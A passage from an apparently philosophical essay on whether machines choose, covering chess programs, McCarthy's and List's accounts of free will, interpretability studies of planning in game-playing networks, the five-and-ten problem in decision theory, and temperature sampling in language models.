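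Consistency tests show whether the odds between two options change with the list. If they do, the probabilities are not fixed properties of the options, and a caller shouldn't carry a threshold over from one list to another. If the odds never change, a single set of strengths predicts every selection, but that doesn't show that anything weighed the options. Someone who draws a ball blindly from an urn with three red balls and two blue ones gets red with probability 0.6, and adding a white ball leaves the odds of red against blue at three to two. These draws satisfy Luce's axiom even though nobody evaluates the balls. Violating the axiom isn't necessarily a fault either, since Sen's guest does so for a good reason. To tell whether a violation has a good reason, researchers need to know what the chooser was responding to. The guest could explain, but Jev returns no explanations, so researchers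 have to change the list and see which changes affect the odds.

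## Chess programs: comparing moves, looking them up, or predicting them

Unlike Jev, many chess programs are open to inspection. Some of the strongest are free to download, and they arrive at their moves in different ways. Even when two programs play the same move in the same position, it may be right to say that only one of them chose it.

### Three routes to one move

Suppose White has a king and a queen, and Black has a king, a rook and a pawn. White's queen can take the pawn, which the rook defends, or retreat to a safe square. Beginners learn to count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1, which puts White ahead by 3.

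A searching program lists White's legal moves and works out the position after each one. It then does the same for Black's replies and scores the resulting positions. Each of White's moves gets the score of the reply that is worst for White, on the assumption that Black will play it. The program plays the move with the highest score.

| White's move | White's lead right after it | Black's best reply | White's lead after the reply |
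|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | 4 | Rook takes queen | −5 |
| Queen retreats | 3 | Pawn advances | 3 |

When the program looks ahead to Black's reply, its ranking of the two moves reverses, so it retreats the queen. Real programs follow moves and replies much further, skip lines that cannot affect the result, and consider far more than the number of pieces.

A program with a stored table does none of this during the game. In the 1980s Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built chess programs that used tables to play endings with five or fewer pieces. Software usually builds such a table by working backwards. It marks every position in which Black is checkmated, then every position from which White can move to one of those, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a marked one, and so on. The finished table can hold a best move for each position. During the game, the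 program looks up the current position and plays the move listed there, such as a queen retreat.

A neural network turns the position into numbers and passes them through a fixed series of layers. It might give the retreat a probability of 0.9 and the capture 0.02, and the program plays the more probable move. The program has no code that lists Black's replies. The network's developers trained it on a very large number of positions, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matched the moves or ratings of a program that searches.

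### Free will in a deterministic program

The AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had earlier reviewed Weizenbaum's book, argues in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) that searching programs do choose. He divides the mechanism behind an action into two parts. One computes the possible actions and their consequences. The other determines which consequences the agent prefers and carries out the action that leads to them.

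McCarthy expresses this in a logical formula called Choose. Under this formula, the actor chooses action 1 if he prefers the situation it would lead to over the one action 2 would lead to, and otherwise chooses action 2. Under a companion formula, the actor does whatever Choose returns. McCarthy's smallest example is "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he has more money. One action would leave John with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so he does the first.

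Nothing about John is random. The theory of consequences covers both actions without determining which one will happen, and John's preference then determines that. (How a program can reason coherently about an action it will not take is a separate problem.) The description of the consequences can also be approximate. A count of pieces is a very incomplete description of a chess position, and McCarthy expects agents to use such approximations.

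McCarthy calls the theory simple because it omits a good deal, including awareness of having a choice, and praise and blame. In an earlier paper (McCarthy 2000), he ascribed "a little free will" to an ordinary chess program because it considers alternatives, and none to a car. He thought people have much more. They compare the consequences of their options in detail, whereas the program compares only scores, and they can think about the whole set of options at once. For example, chess players call a position cramped when few moves avoid disaster, and they try to cramp their opponents.

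By this standard, the searching program chooses to retreat the queen and the table program does not. McCarthy illustrated the difference with Thompson's endgame programs and with noughts and crosses, which has so few positions that a table could produce all the same moves as a program that compares its options. Whether a system has free will in his sense therefore "depends on its structure and not just on its behavior".

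Changing the piece values shows how the programs differ. If someone raised the value of a pawn to 20, White would be behind by 16 after retreating and by only 5 after giving up the queen for the pawn. The searching program would then take the pawn, but the table program would keep retreating until someone built a new table.

The software that built the table compared moves before this game began, much as a bank's managers set a cut-off before they hear of a particular applicant. McCarthy remarks that people often practise to replace comparison with automatic reaction, so on his account a grandmaster who plays ten opening moves from memory is not choosing them at the board.

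But McCarthy's examples make the line between search and tables look clearer than it is. Many endgame tables store a value for each position, such as the number of moves until checkmate, instead of a move. A program using such a table has to generate each legal move, look up the position it leads to and play the move with the best value, which fits the Choose formula exactly. The program looks only one move ahead, but McCarthy says that the simplest form of free will needs only one branching. His argument therefore seems to work only against tables that store moves.

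McCarthy also thought that behaviour could be evidence of structure. He proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or right. The prize then bounces off six baffles, which the experimenter resets at random to one of 64 settings, and lands with either the ape or a rival. If an ape that had practised on 32 settings succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the bounces. The ape could not have succeeded by memorising the settings one by one, but it might have learned a rule of thumb that happened to work on the new ones too.

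### List's three conditions

Like McCarthy, the philosopher Christian List holds in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024, revised 2025) that deterministic machinery does not rule out free will. In his view, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions.

- **Intentional agency:** the system pursues goals on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a target or ranks possible outcomes.
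- **Alternative possibilities:** at least sometimes, the system has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** the system's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether the best explanation of its behaviour assumes that it does. He takes this method from Daniel Dennett, who held that something is an agent if we can usefully predict it by attributing beliefs and goals to it. List prefers to treat a good explanation as evidence that the agency is real, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real.

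His example of causal control is a committee member who raises an arm to vote yes. Without the intention to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances, it would still have gone up. The exact state of the member's neurons fails this test because it is too specific, since the arm would also have gone up if that state had been slightly different.

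The condition about alternatives is the hardest to reconcile with a deterministic machine. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a program rates two moves as equally good and breaks ties by its clock, moving the rook if the reading is even and the knight if it is odd. Only one move is possible given the exact state of the hardware, but either is possible given only the program's goals and beliefs, which leave out the clock. List argues that this second kind of possibility is the one that matters for free will, because choices belong to the level at which we explain actions.

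McCarthy had described something similar. He wrote that superhuman Martians could compute a chess program's next move from its electronic state, whereas a human player might be able to rule out the disastrous moves but not to tell which of two others the program would make. He regarded the player's picture as an approximation to a deterministic program. List gives the coarser description more weight. A sceptic will object that this description shows alternatives only because it omits whatever determined the move, which in the example was a clock unrelated to the program's reasons.

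List also says that an agent can be predictable and still choose. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but the choice is still his. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with the levels argument. A description of List's beliefs and desires would include his dislike of alcohol, which seems to leave a soft drink as his only possible order. He can say that he could have ordered wine only in the looser sense that he would have if he had wanted to, and that sense doesn't require levels.

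### Why List denies that a chess computer chooses

A searching chess program fits List's description of an agent fairly well, because it has several options, evaluates them against a goal and selects one on that basis. But he thinks it would be counterintuitive to say it had free will. We can also describe the program as a system whose states are chess positions, with a rule that takes each position to the next. This description mentions no goals or choices and seems to explain the program's behaviour just as well. List holds that we should attribute free will only where an explanation in terms of choice is better than the alternatives. He thinks this is often true of people, never of thermostats, and possibly of AI systems too complex to explain in any other way. Some language-model agents might be that complex.

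This argument works for the ending with five pieces, because someone could write the rule out position by position, and talk of goals would add little to it. Nobody can write out the rule for the whole game, because there are far too many positions. The practical way to state it is that the program plays the move with the highest score, which again describes the program as choosing. List admits in a footnote that one might argue this. If this latter argument is right, his own principle favours crediting a full-strength chess program with choice.

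He could answer that programmers explain chess software without mentioning goals when they go through its code line by line. They do, but the better explanation depends on the question. A programmer needs the code to find out why the program crashed, while an opponent who wants to know why it gave up a rook learns more from hearing that the sacrifice exposed the king. It would be odd if who was asking determined whether the program chose the sacrifice.

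The principle also has trouble distinguishing the table program from the searching program, because the wish to win explains both programs' moves equally well to an opponent who cannot see inside them. List can separate them with his condition of causal control. The searching program meets it, but the table program does not, because it contains no preference that anyone could change to get a different move. He is then relying on the programs' structure, as McCarthy does.

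*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology, argues that List's conditions for free will are too weak. The philosophers accept the conditions as necessary but say that a system meeting all of them has only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue a goal without moment-to-moment human help. Strong free will would also require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which they think takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Moral responsibility would require still more. They worry that under weaker requirements, developers will blame the system for decisions the developers made themselves.

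That worry is reasonable, but List already says that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. The critique also says he denies that higher-level states cause anything, which is hard to reconcile with his condition of causal control. A chess program does fail the requirement about goals, since it cannot give up the aim of winning, any more than Watson could. But a human player who never questions that aim still chooses between moves. Being able to revise one's goals may matter for whether someone is a free person without being necessary for each choice that person makes.

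### Grandmaster chess without search

McCarthy conjectured that successful chess programs must have at least his simple kind of free will, because the full game has too many positions to list in a table. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how well a network could play without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading search program, rate every legal move in each position. They trained networks to reproduce these 15.3 billion ratings.

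The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it cannot have solved most of them from memory. The network therefore passed roughly the test that McCarthy set for the ape.

Whether the result refutes his conjecture depends on the network. The team compared small versions of three designs, each with 9 million parameters.

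| What the network predicts | What the program plays | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a position | The move leading to the worst position for the opponent | 77.5% |
| The value of a move | The move with the highest value | 83.3% |
| Stockfish's own move | The most probable move | 65.7% |

The design that values positions satisfies the Choose formula, since the program works out the result of each move and compares the results. The design that values moves, which the team used for its strongest network, compares actions without working out their results. McCarthy wrote a version of his formula for this case but doubted it, because he didn't see how to represent a preference between actions except as a preference between their results. The design that predicts Stockfish's move looks like what he called a situation-action rule, which involves no free will. The scores don't show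 that comparing moves improves play, because the network that valued moves had far more training data. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three designs the same amount, the results largely confirmed that the extra data was the main reason for its lead.

When the strongest network rated several moves as almost certain to win, the ratings all fell into the top category, so the program had no basis for choosing one over another. It also kept no record of its own plan, so it might start on one route to checkmate, switch to another on the next move and occasionally fail to win. The team used Stockfish to settle these cases.

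On this evidence, whether a network chooses would depend on whether a few lines of code around it compare its outputs. That seems a weak basis for the distinction, unless something like a comparison also happens inside the network.

### Look-ahead inside a network

McCarthy doubted that a frog compares two flies before it flicks out its tongue at one, but he described evidence that would change his mind. The part of the frog's brain that responds to the taste of a fly would also become active when the frog only saw each of the two flies in turn, and the frog would then consistently take one or the other depending on the taste.

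Researchers have since found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine searches, but its first suggestions come from a network that takes a single position and gives a probability for every legal move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network on its own, using 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network only recognised good-looking knight moves, the square h4 should have little effect on its output.

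The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each square. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the third move would end, such as h4 here, the probability of the correct first move typically fell by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations for most other squares had far less effect. They also found a single number, out of about 1.5 million of its type, that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the probability of the correct first move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A simple program that read the network's activations could predict where the third move would go with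 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when it read those of a network with random weights.

This shows that the network computes something about the future and uses it, at least in difficult tactical positions. It doesn't yet show that the network meets McCarthy's standard, which requires comparing alternatives. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

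Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two good lines to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disturbing the square of the first move in one line made the network favour the other, and disturbing the square of the third move often did too. This shift suggests that each move's score depends on what would follow from it, and the last step of the program compares the scores, which is all the Choose formula requires. The shift alone doesn't show that the network weighs the two lines against each other as it goes along, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that weakens one move strengthens its rivals. Cruz adds that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

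*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a newer Leela network evaluates moves separately and compares them late. The researchers broke the network's computation into small components, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they identified the 100 most influential components. On average, the two moves shared only 7% of the components involved, and 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move.

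Lin and colleagues also changed what the network represented about a position. In one case, White could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, and the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%. A black rook covered the neighbouring square g7 but not h7. When they copied the signal for "covered by an enemy rook" from g7 to h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. This makes sense, because a rook covering h7 could have taken the queen. The signal behaves much like a belief about the position, and changing it changes the network's preference between moves, which is close to what List requires for causal control.

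### Making a network take the longer route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found stronger evidence of planning in another game, Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The network had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. The researchers could read from its activations the route it was going to push each box along. The routes grew from the boxes and the targets until they met, changed when the first route turned out to be blocked, and became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first step.

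Bush and colleagues then edited these plans. In 200 specially built levels, the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added signals that meant "never step here" along the short route, and one that pointed towards the long route. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28–34% with random signals. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–31% with random signals.

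By their definition, a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. This is very close to McCarthy's two-part mechanism. The experiments most strongly support the third part, that the network's plans guide its actions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples in which it dropped a blocked route for a better one.

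McCarthy distinguished programs that compare consequences from programs that react, and a network without explicit search seemed to belong to the second group. These findings suggest that the same network can do either. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position, and in a quiet one it may rely on general patterns, as a human player would. If so, McCarthy's distinction still holds, but we have to apply it to each move separately when we ask whether the network chooses.

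### When the network finds the move and plays another

Choosing in McCarthy's sense also requires the comparison to determine what the program does, and in Leela's network it sometimes doesn't. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The network showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead.

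The same network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move that the network ranked highest. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers bias the network towards safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

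The Choose formula distinguishes programs that choose from those that don't only if we can measure what a system prefers independently of what determines its output. If a preference is just whatever determines the output, every program satisfies the formula, including the one that reads its move from a table. So saying that the network prefers safety isn't enough to show that it chooses. The estimate of winning chances is an independent measure, and by that measure the network often played the move with the worse consequences. The full engine, which adds explicit search to the network, finds the correct moves if it has enough time to compare the positions they lead to.

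## The five-and-ten problem: a program that reasons about its own options

A chess program that searches ahead works out what would follow from many moves it will never play. This causes no difficulty, because the program is not on the board and the rules of chess do not determine which legal move it will make. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a program that is part of the world it reasons about. If the program and its world are both deterministic, the program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear which actions it "could have taken" and what would have happened if it had taken one of them.

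A program that ranks its options by their consequences needs an answer to both questions. McCarthy's account of choice assumes that the program's theory of consequences leaves open which action it will take, and List finds alternatives by leaving the hardware out of the description. But a program that can read its own code may be able to work out which action it will take, and it is then unclear what it should assume about the others.

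### Two accounts of "could"

The AI researcher Gary Drescher gave one answer in a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). Drescher imagines a virtual world whose program fixes everything that will ever happen in it. An agent there will get some fruit if it steps right and fall off a cliff if it steps left. It works out both outcomes, prefers the fruit and steps right. For Drescher, choosing is a computation that selects an action by how desirable things would be if the agent took it. The outcome was settled from the start, but so is the total when a computer adds a list of numbers, and the computer is still really adding. The agent also still has reason to deliberate, because it avoids the cliff only by considering what would happen if it stepped left.

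The comparison with addition shows that a process can take place even when its outcome is settled. It doesn't show that the process should be called choice, and Weizenbaum could accept the whole description while calling it deciding rather than choice. Drescher also admits that a fully convincing argument would need a theory of what "would be" the case if an agent acted differently, which the talk doesn't provide.

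Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, uses early planning programs to explain what "could" means. Such a program starts with a list of actions and a goal, and it keeps a growing collection of states that it has found a way to reach, which Yudkowsky labels "reachable". Someone who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can label Berkeley reachable without driving anywhere. The actions are labelled reachable from the start, because otherwise the program would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains plan in a similar way, and that the sense that one could do something is what this label feels like from the inside.

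On this view, people can truthfully say "I could jump off this cliff", meaning that they would if they wanted to, even if physics guarantees that they never will want to. Choosers need this looser sense of "could have done otherwise" because a program can't skip comparing the alternatives and return the only action it can return. It has to compare them to find out which action that is. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent can decide only if there is first a state in which it does not yet know what it will decide. The five-and-ten problem arises when a program's reasoning about itself interferes with that state.

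### How a valid proof leads to the smaller bill

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described a deterministic program that considers alternatives even though it has its own code and its world's. It searches for mathematical proofs of statements such as "if this program returns action a, the payoff is u", and returns the action with the highest payoff it finds. Benja Fallenstein pointed out that programs like this might find proofs that are valid but useless for choosing.

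Suppose such a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the amount of money it gets matters. In the version in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the program spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x is more than y. It takes the five if it finds such a proof, and the ten otherwise. One would expect it to find none, because the program gets whichever bill it takes. But let S be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0".

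1. Suppose that S has a proof. With enough time, the program will find it.
2. The proof puts the five ahead of the ten, so the program takes the five and gets $5. This makes the first half of S true.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, and the program does not take the ten.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. Steps 1 to 3 relied only on the code of the program and its world, so the program's own proof system can prove this too.
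5. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that whenever such a system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", it can also prove S. So S has a proof.
6. The program finds a proof and takes the five.

Step 5 is the surprising one. By Löb's theorem, even a reliable proof system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" only when it can also prove S.

S is true because the program acted on it, much as a forecast that a bank will fail can make the bank fail. More time to think wouldn't help, because the program's proof contains no error to find. But S is the wrong sort of statement to choose by. Someone comparing the two bills wants to know what would happen if they took the ten. They would have $10. The second half of S is true only because the program won't take the ten, and "If the program takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason.

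The example is a little contrived. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased it by having the program take the five in response to a proof and the ten by default. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the program in one version is hard-coded to look for a single arbitrary statement, so it is no longer trying to maximise anything.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses a program that is harder to dismiss in this way. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family of proposals these programs belong to.) For each bill, the program tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. Suppose it first tests $5 for the five and $0 for the ten. If it had a proof that it won't take the ten, it could prove that the ten yields $0, so it would record $0 and take the five. The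 program can prove this conditional about itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that it won't take the ten. If it had first tested $10 for the ten, it would have taken the ten. So a program that does compare its options can still fail because of the order in which it tests the payoffs.

### Repairs and their costs

Telling the program to look for short proofs first may not solve the problem. It is easy to prove that the five yields $5 and the ten yields $10, so the program should find these proofs before it finds S, but spurious proofs can be short too. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev considers a world that performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A proof that the ten yields $10 has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it, because it concerns a part of the code that never runs. So the problem could return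 just because the world became harder to predict.

Another idea is to make the program uncertain about what it will do, since no real program can be sure that its hardware works. If every action has a probability above zero, the program avoids the division by zero that LawZero's guardrail also has to avoid. But its answers may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent reasons that if it goes right, it is probably damaged, and that damage has many other bad consequences. So it goes left, even if the path on the right is better.

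*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reports the same phenomenon in a program that takes its probabilities from a simulated betting market. Bets on an action's outcome are void if the program doesn't take that action. A trader can therefore bet that the better action would turn out badly without ever losing money, because those bets make the program take the other action.

Making the program try each action occasionally at random would expose such bets, but only if the program can't predict when it is about to experiment and has many similar situations to learn from. What it learns may also be misleading, because an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an extremely good judge of character. A single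 unplanned theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it or treats it as an anomaly. If the applicant already intended to steal, the interviewer would notice and not hire them.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traces the problem to the need to compare actions. A program that takes any action it can prove will yield at least $7 doesn't need to work out what the other actions would yield. A proof can't wrongly lead it to take the five, because it would take the five only if the five really did yield at least $7. But someone has to set the figure. If it were $5, the program might take the five, and if it were $12, no action would qualify. The problem also returns if the program has a default action and departs from it only for something provably better, because it must then compare the two. The program that avoids the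 problem therefore doesn't rank its options, and on McCarthy's account it would hardly be choosing.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) offers a more successful repair. Slepnev adds a first step to the program, which he credits partly to Vladimir Nesov and calls playing "chicken with the universe". If the program can prove that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Suppose it could prove that taking the ten yields $0. It can also prove that taking the ten yields $10, and since both can't happen, it could prove that it won't take the ten. It would then take the ten, and its proof system would have proved something false. A sound proof system never does that, so the proof that the ten yields $0 cannot exist, and the program goes on to compare $5 with $10.

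A suitable search order has the same effect. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a program that starts with the best possible outcome, takes the first action that provably leads there, and moves on to the next-best outcome only if it finds none. If this program could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. It would then take that action and contradict the proof, unless another action really did lead to the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen proved that for the simple programs in his model, only playing chicken, or checking the highest possible payoff first for every action, guarantees the best result.

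These versions need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a given program will ever stop, and so whether a search for a proof will succeed. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, not to write usable software. A more troubling problem is that the program deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing and doesn't know whether a program that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to programs that reason with probabilities. Still, the rule's success gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea that choosers must not know their decision until they have made it. Yudkowsky thought that any decision procedure would have this ignorance automatically, but a program with a halting oracle has to preserve it deliberately.

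Searching from the best outcome down also works only when a program analyses itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the method to another program, which always outputs "Low", although it would get 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". The program provably never outputs "Medium", so the statement "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3" is logically true because its condition is never met, and the method can recommend "Medium". They ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for it to choose "High". One could ask much the same about a chess program that reads its moves from a table.

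### What would change along with the action

Even without spurious proofs, a program has to work out what else would change if it acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a deterministic program in a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, which they describe as the standard academic theory, counts only what an action causes, so a program using it compares its own actions while holding the copy's fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the program ranks defecting first.

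But the copy will do whatever the program does, so either both get 2 or both get 1. A program that takes this into account ranks cooperating first. The options, payoffs and known facts are the same in both cases, and the ranking reverses because of how the program imagines the action it won't take. Many decision theorists defend the first ranking, while Soares and Fallenstein prefer the second.

Drescher prefers the second too, and accepts a strange consequence. If a man in a deterministic universe raises his hand today, then the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to a raised hand today. Had he kept it down, the universe back then would have been in a state that led to a lowered hand. Drescher concludes that the man has exactly as much choice about this past fact as about raising his hand, although he causes only the hand's movement. For Drescher, this shows that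 choice doesn't always require causal influence, though some readers will take it as a reason to reject the method. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still listed as an open problem how an agent should reason about an action it can prove it won't take.

### What an option is

Soares and Fallenstein assume that the set of actions is already given. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks what belongs in such a set. Suppose a walker finds a blueberry shrub but thinks the berries might be poisonous tutsan berries. "Eat a blueberry" can't be one of the walker's options, even though that is what the walker would be doing. The description rules out poison, so the option would look safe however worried the walker was. "Eat something" is too vague, because it also covers eating a cracker from the walker's bag.

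Schwarz suggests that each option should be something the chooser can bring about, that the options together should cover everything the chooser can do, and that no option should be a vaguer version of another. These conditions are hard to meet without building in facts the chooser doesn't know. A marksman, for example, can hold a rifle in thousands of slightly different ways and has voluntary control over which. Precise angles would distinguish them, but the marksman doesn't know the angles. The marksman understands "aim at the target", but that description covers too many of them. Describing the options as decisions doesn't help much, because the marksman doesn't knowingly decide on an angle either.

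Schwarz finds a solution in the way AI researchers usually represent a robot's options. Suppose a robot can send its motors a signal that normally moves it to the left. The option is a bare label for that signal rather than "move left", because a slippery floor or a glass wall might prevent the movement. The robot attaches probabilities to the label, such as 0.8 for moving left and 0.2 for staying put, and revises them when it learns more about the floor. Schwarz proposes modelling human choosers the same way, with a label for each inner state that can control what a person does. The label describes nothing, so it can't contain anything that the chooser doesn't know.

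Schwarz's proposal would presumably also block the spurious proof, because it makes the labels logically independent of all ordinary statements about the world, so a program couldn't prove from its code alone that it will never select a certain label. But this leaves out the connection between the label and the code, which the program in the five-and-ten problem knows about. Schwarz also restricts the theory to choosers with full control over their decisions. This excludes, for example, someone whose brain is being watched by a demon that will strike if they are about to decide to turn left. The proposal explains how to represent options once we assume that the chooser can select any of them.

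### Programs that get a list of actions

An engineer might reply that practical systems don't face these problems because somebody gives them a list of actions. A chess program gets its legal moves from the rules, Jev gets its options from the caller, and Watson's buzzing program had only two options. Such a program can evaluate an action by calculating its result in a model of the world, without reasoning about what its own code will do. When a reader of Slepnev's 2010 article asked what the search for proofs added to this simpler method, Slepnev answered "not much", except that the program would detect copies of itself elsewhere in the world. The article was meant to show that a program with perfect self-knowledge can still consider alternatives.

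The engineer is right about these systems, and Demski and Garrabrant, who aren't worried that intelligent machines will leave ten-dollar bills behind, would not disagree. They argue that anyone who puts different actions into a model has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the work. The rules of chess provide it, but it is harder to make for a program that could overheat the computer it runs on, an example from Soares and Fallenstein. Some actions take more calculation than others, so the program's thinking also has consequences, which a model may miss if it treats the program only as a source of actions.

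So ranking requires a set of options and a way to evaluate the ones not taken, and it provides neither. A system that gets both from its designers may still choose, since Watson's human opponents also played by rules that others had set. The five-and-ten problem also doesn't show that people have an ability that machines must lack. A woman who knows she will take the ten may have an absurd idea of what taking the five would involve, such as that she would have to be blind, and she takes the ten anyway. Demski and Garrabrant think human decision-making does something here that they don't yet understand. Unless someone explains what it is, it would be hard to argue that no machine could do it.

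## Language models: whether sampling a word is choosing it

The programs in the five-and-ten problem went wrong by reasoning about which option they would take. A language model can write without doing this. Its developers give it a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each time the model adds to a text, it scores every token, and a separate step then returns one of them, often by a random draw. If the words of an answer are drawn at random, it is hard to see how the model could have chosen them.

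### From scores to a word

Suppose someone asks a model whether to take a job offer, and the model has so far written "I would". It gives "accept" a score of 2, "decline" 1 and "wait" 0. (The example ignores all other tokens, which would have much lower scores.) A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = e^(score/T) / (the sum of e^(score/T) over all words)

Here e is about 2.72, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change. At temperature 1, the three powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so "accept" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. These powers are the strengths in Luce's formula. A lower temperature gives the top word a higher probability.

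| Word | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Always take the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1 |
| decline | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| wait | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |

The sampling step then generates a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, it returns "accept" if the number is below 0.67, "decline" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "wait" if it is higher. The model adds the word to the text and scores the whole vocabulary again. Many samplers drop unlikely words before generating the number. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. With k at 2 or p at 0.9, "wait" drops out and the probability of "accept" rises to 0.73.

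At temperature 1, the model would write "decline" in about a quarter of such conversations. It would then have to continue from "I would decline", so a single draw could reverse the advice. The random number generator hasn't chosen anything, since it doesn't evaluate the job. If the sampler always takes the top word, the model advises accepting every time, although its scores are the same. So if there is any choosing, it must happen in the computation of the scores or over the longer process of writing a whole answer.

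### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for what they write. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
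4. Systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the link between responsibility and commitment by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. People blame only the deceiver, whose action expresses a commitment, though a bad one.

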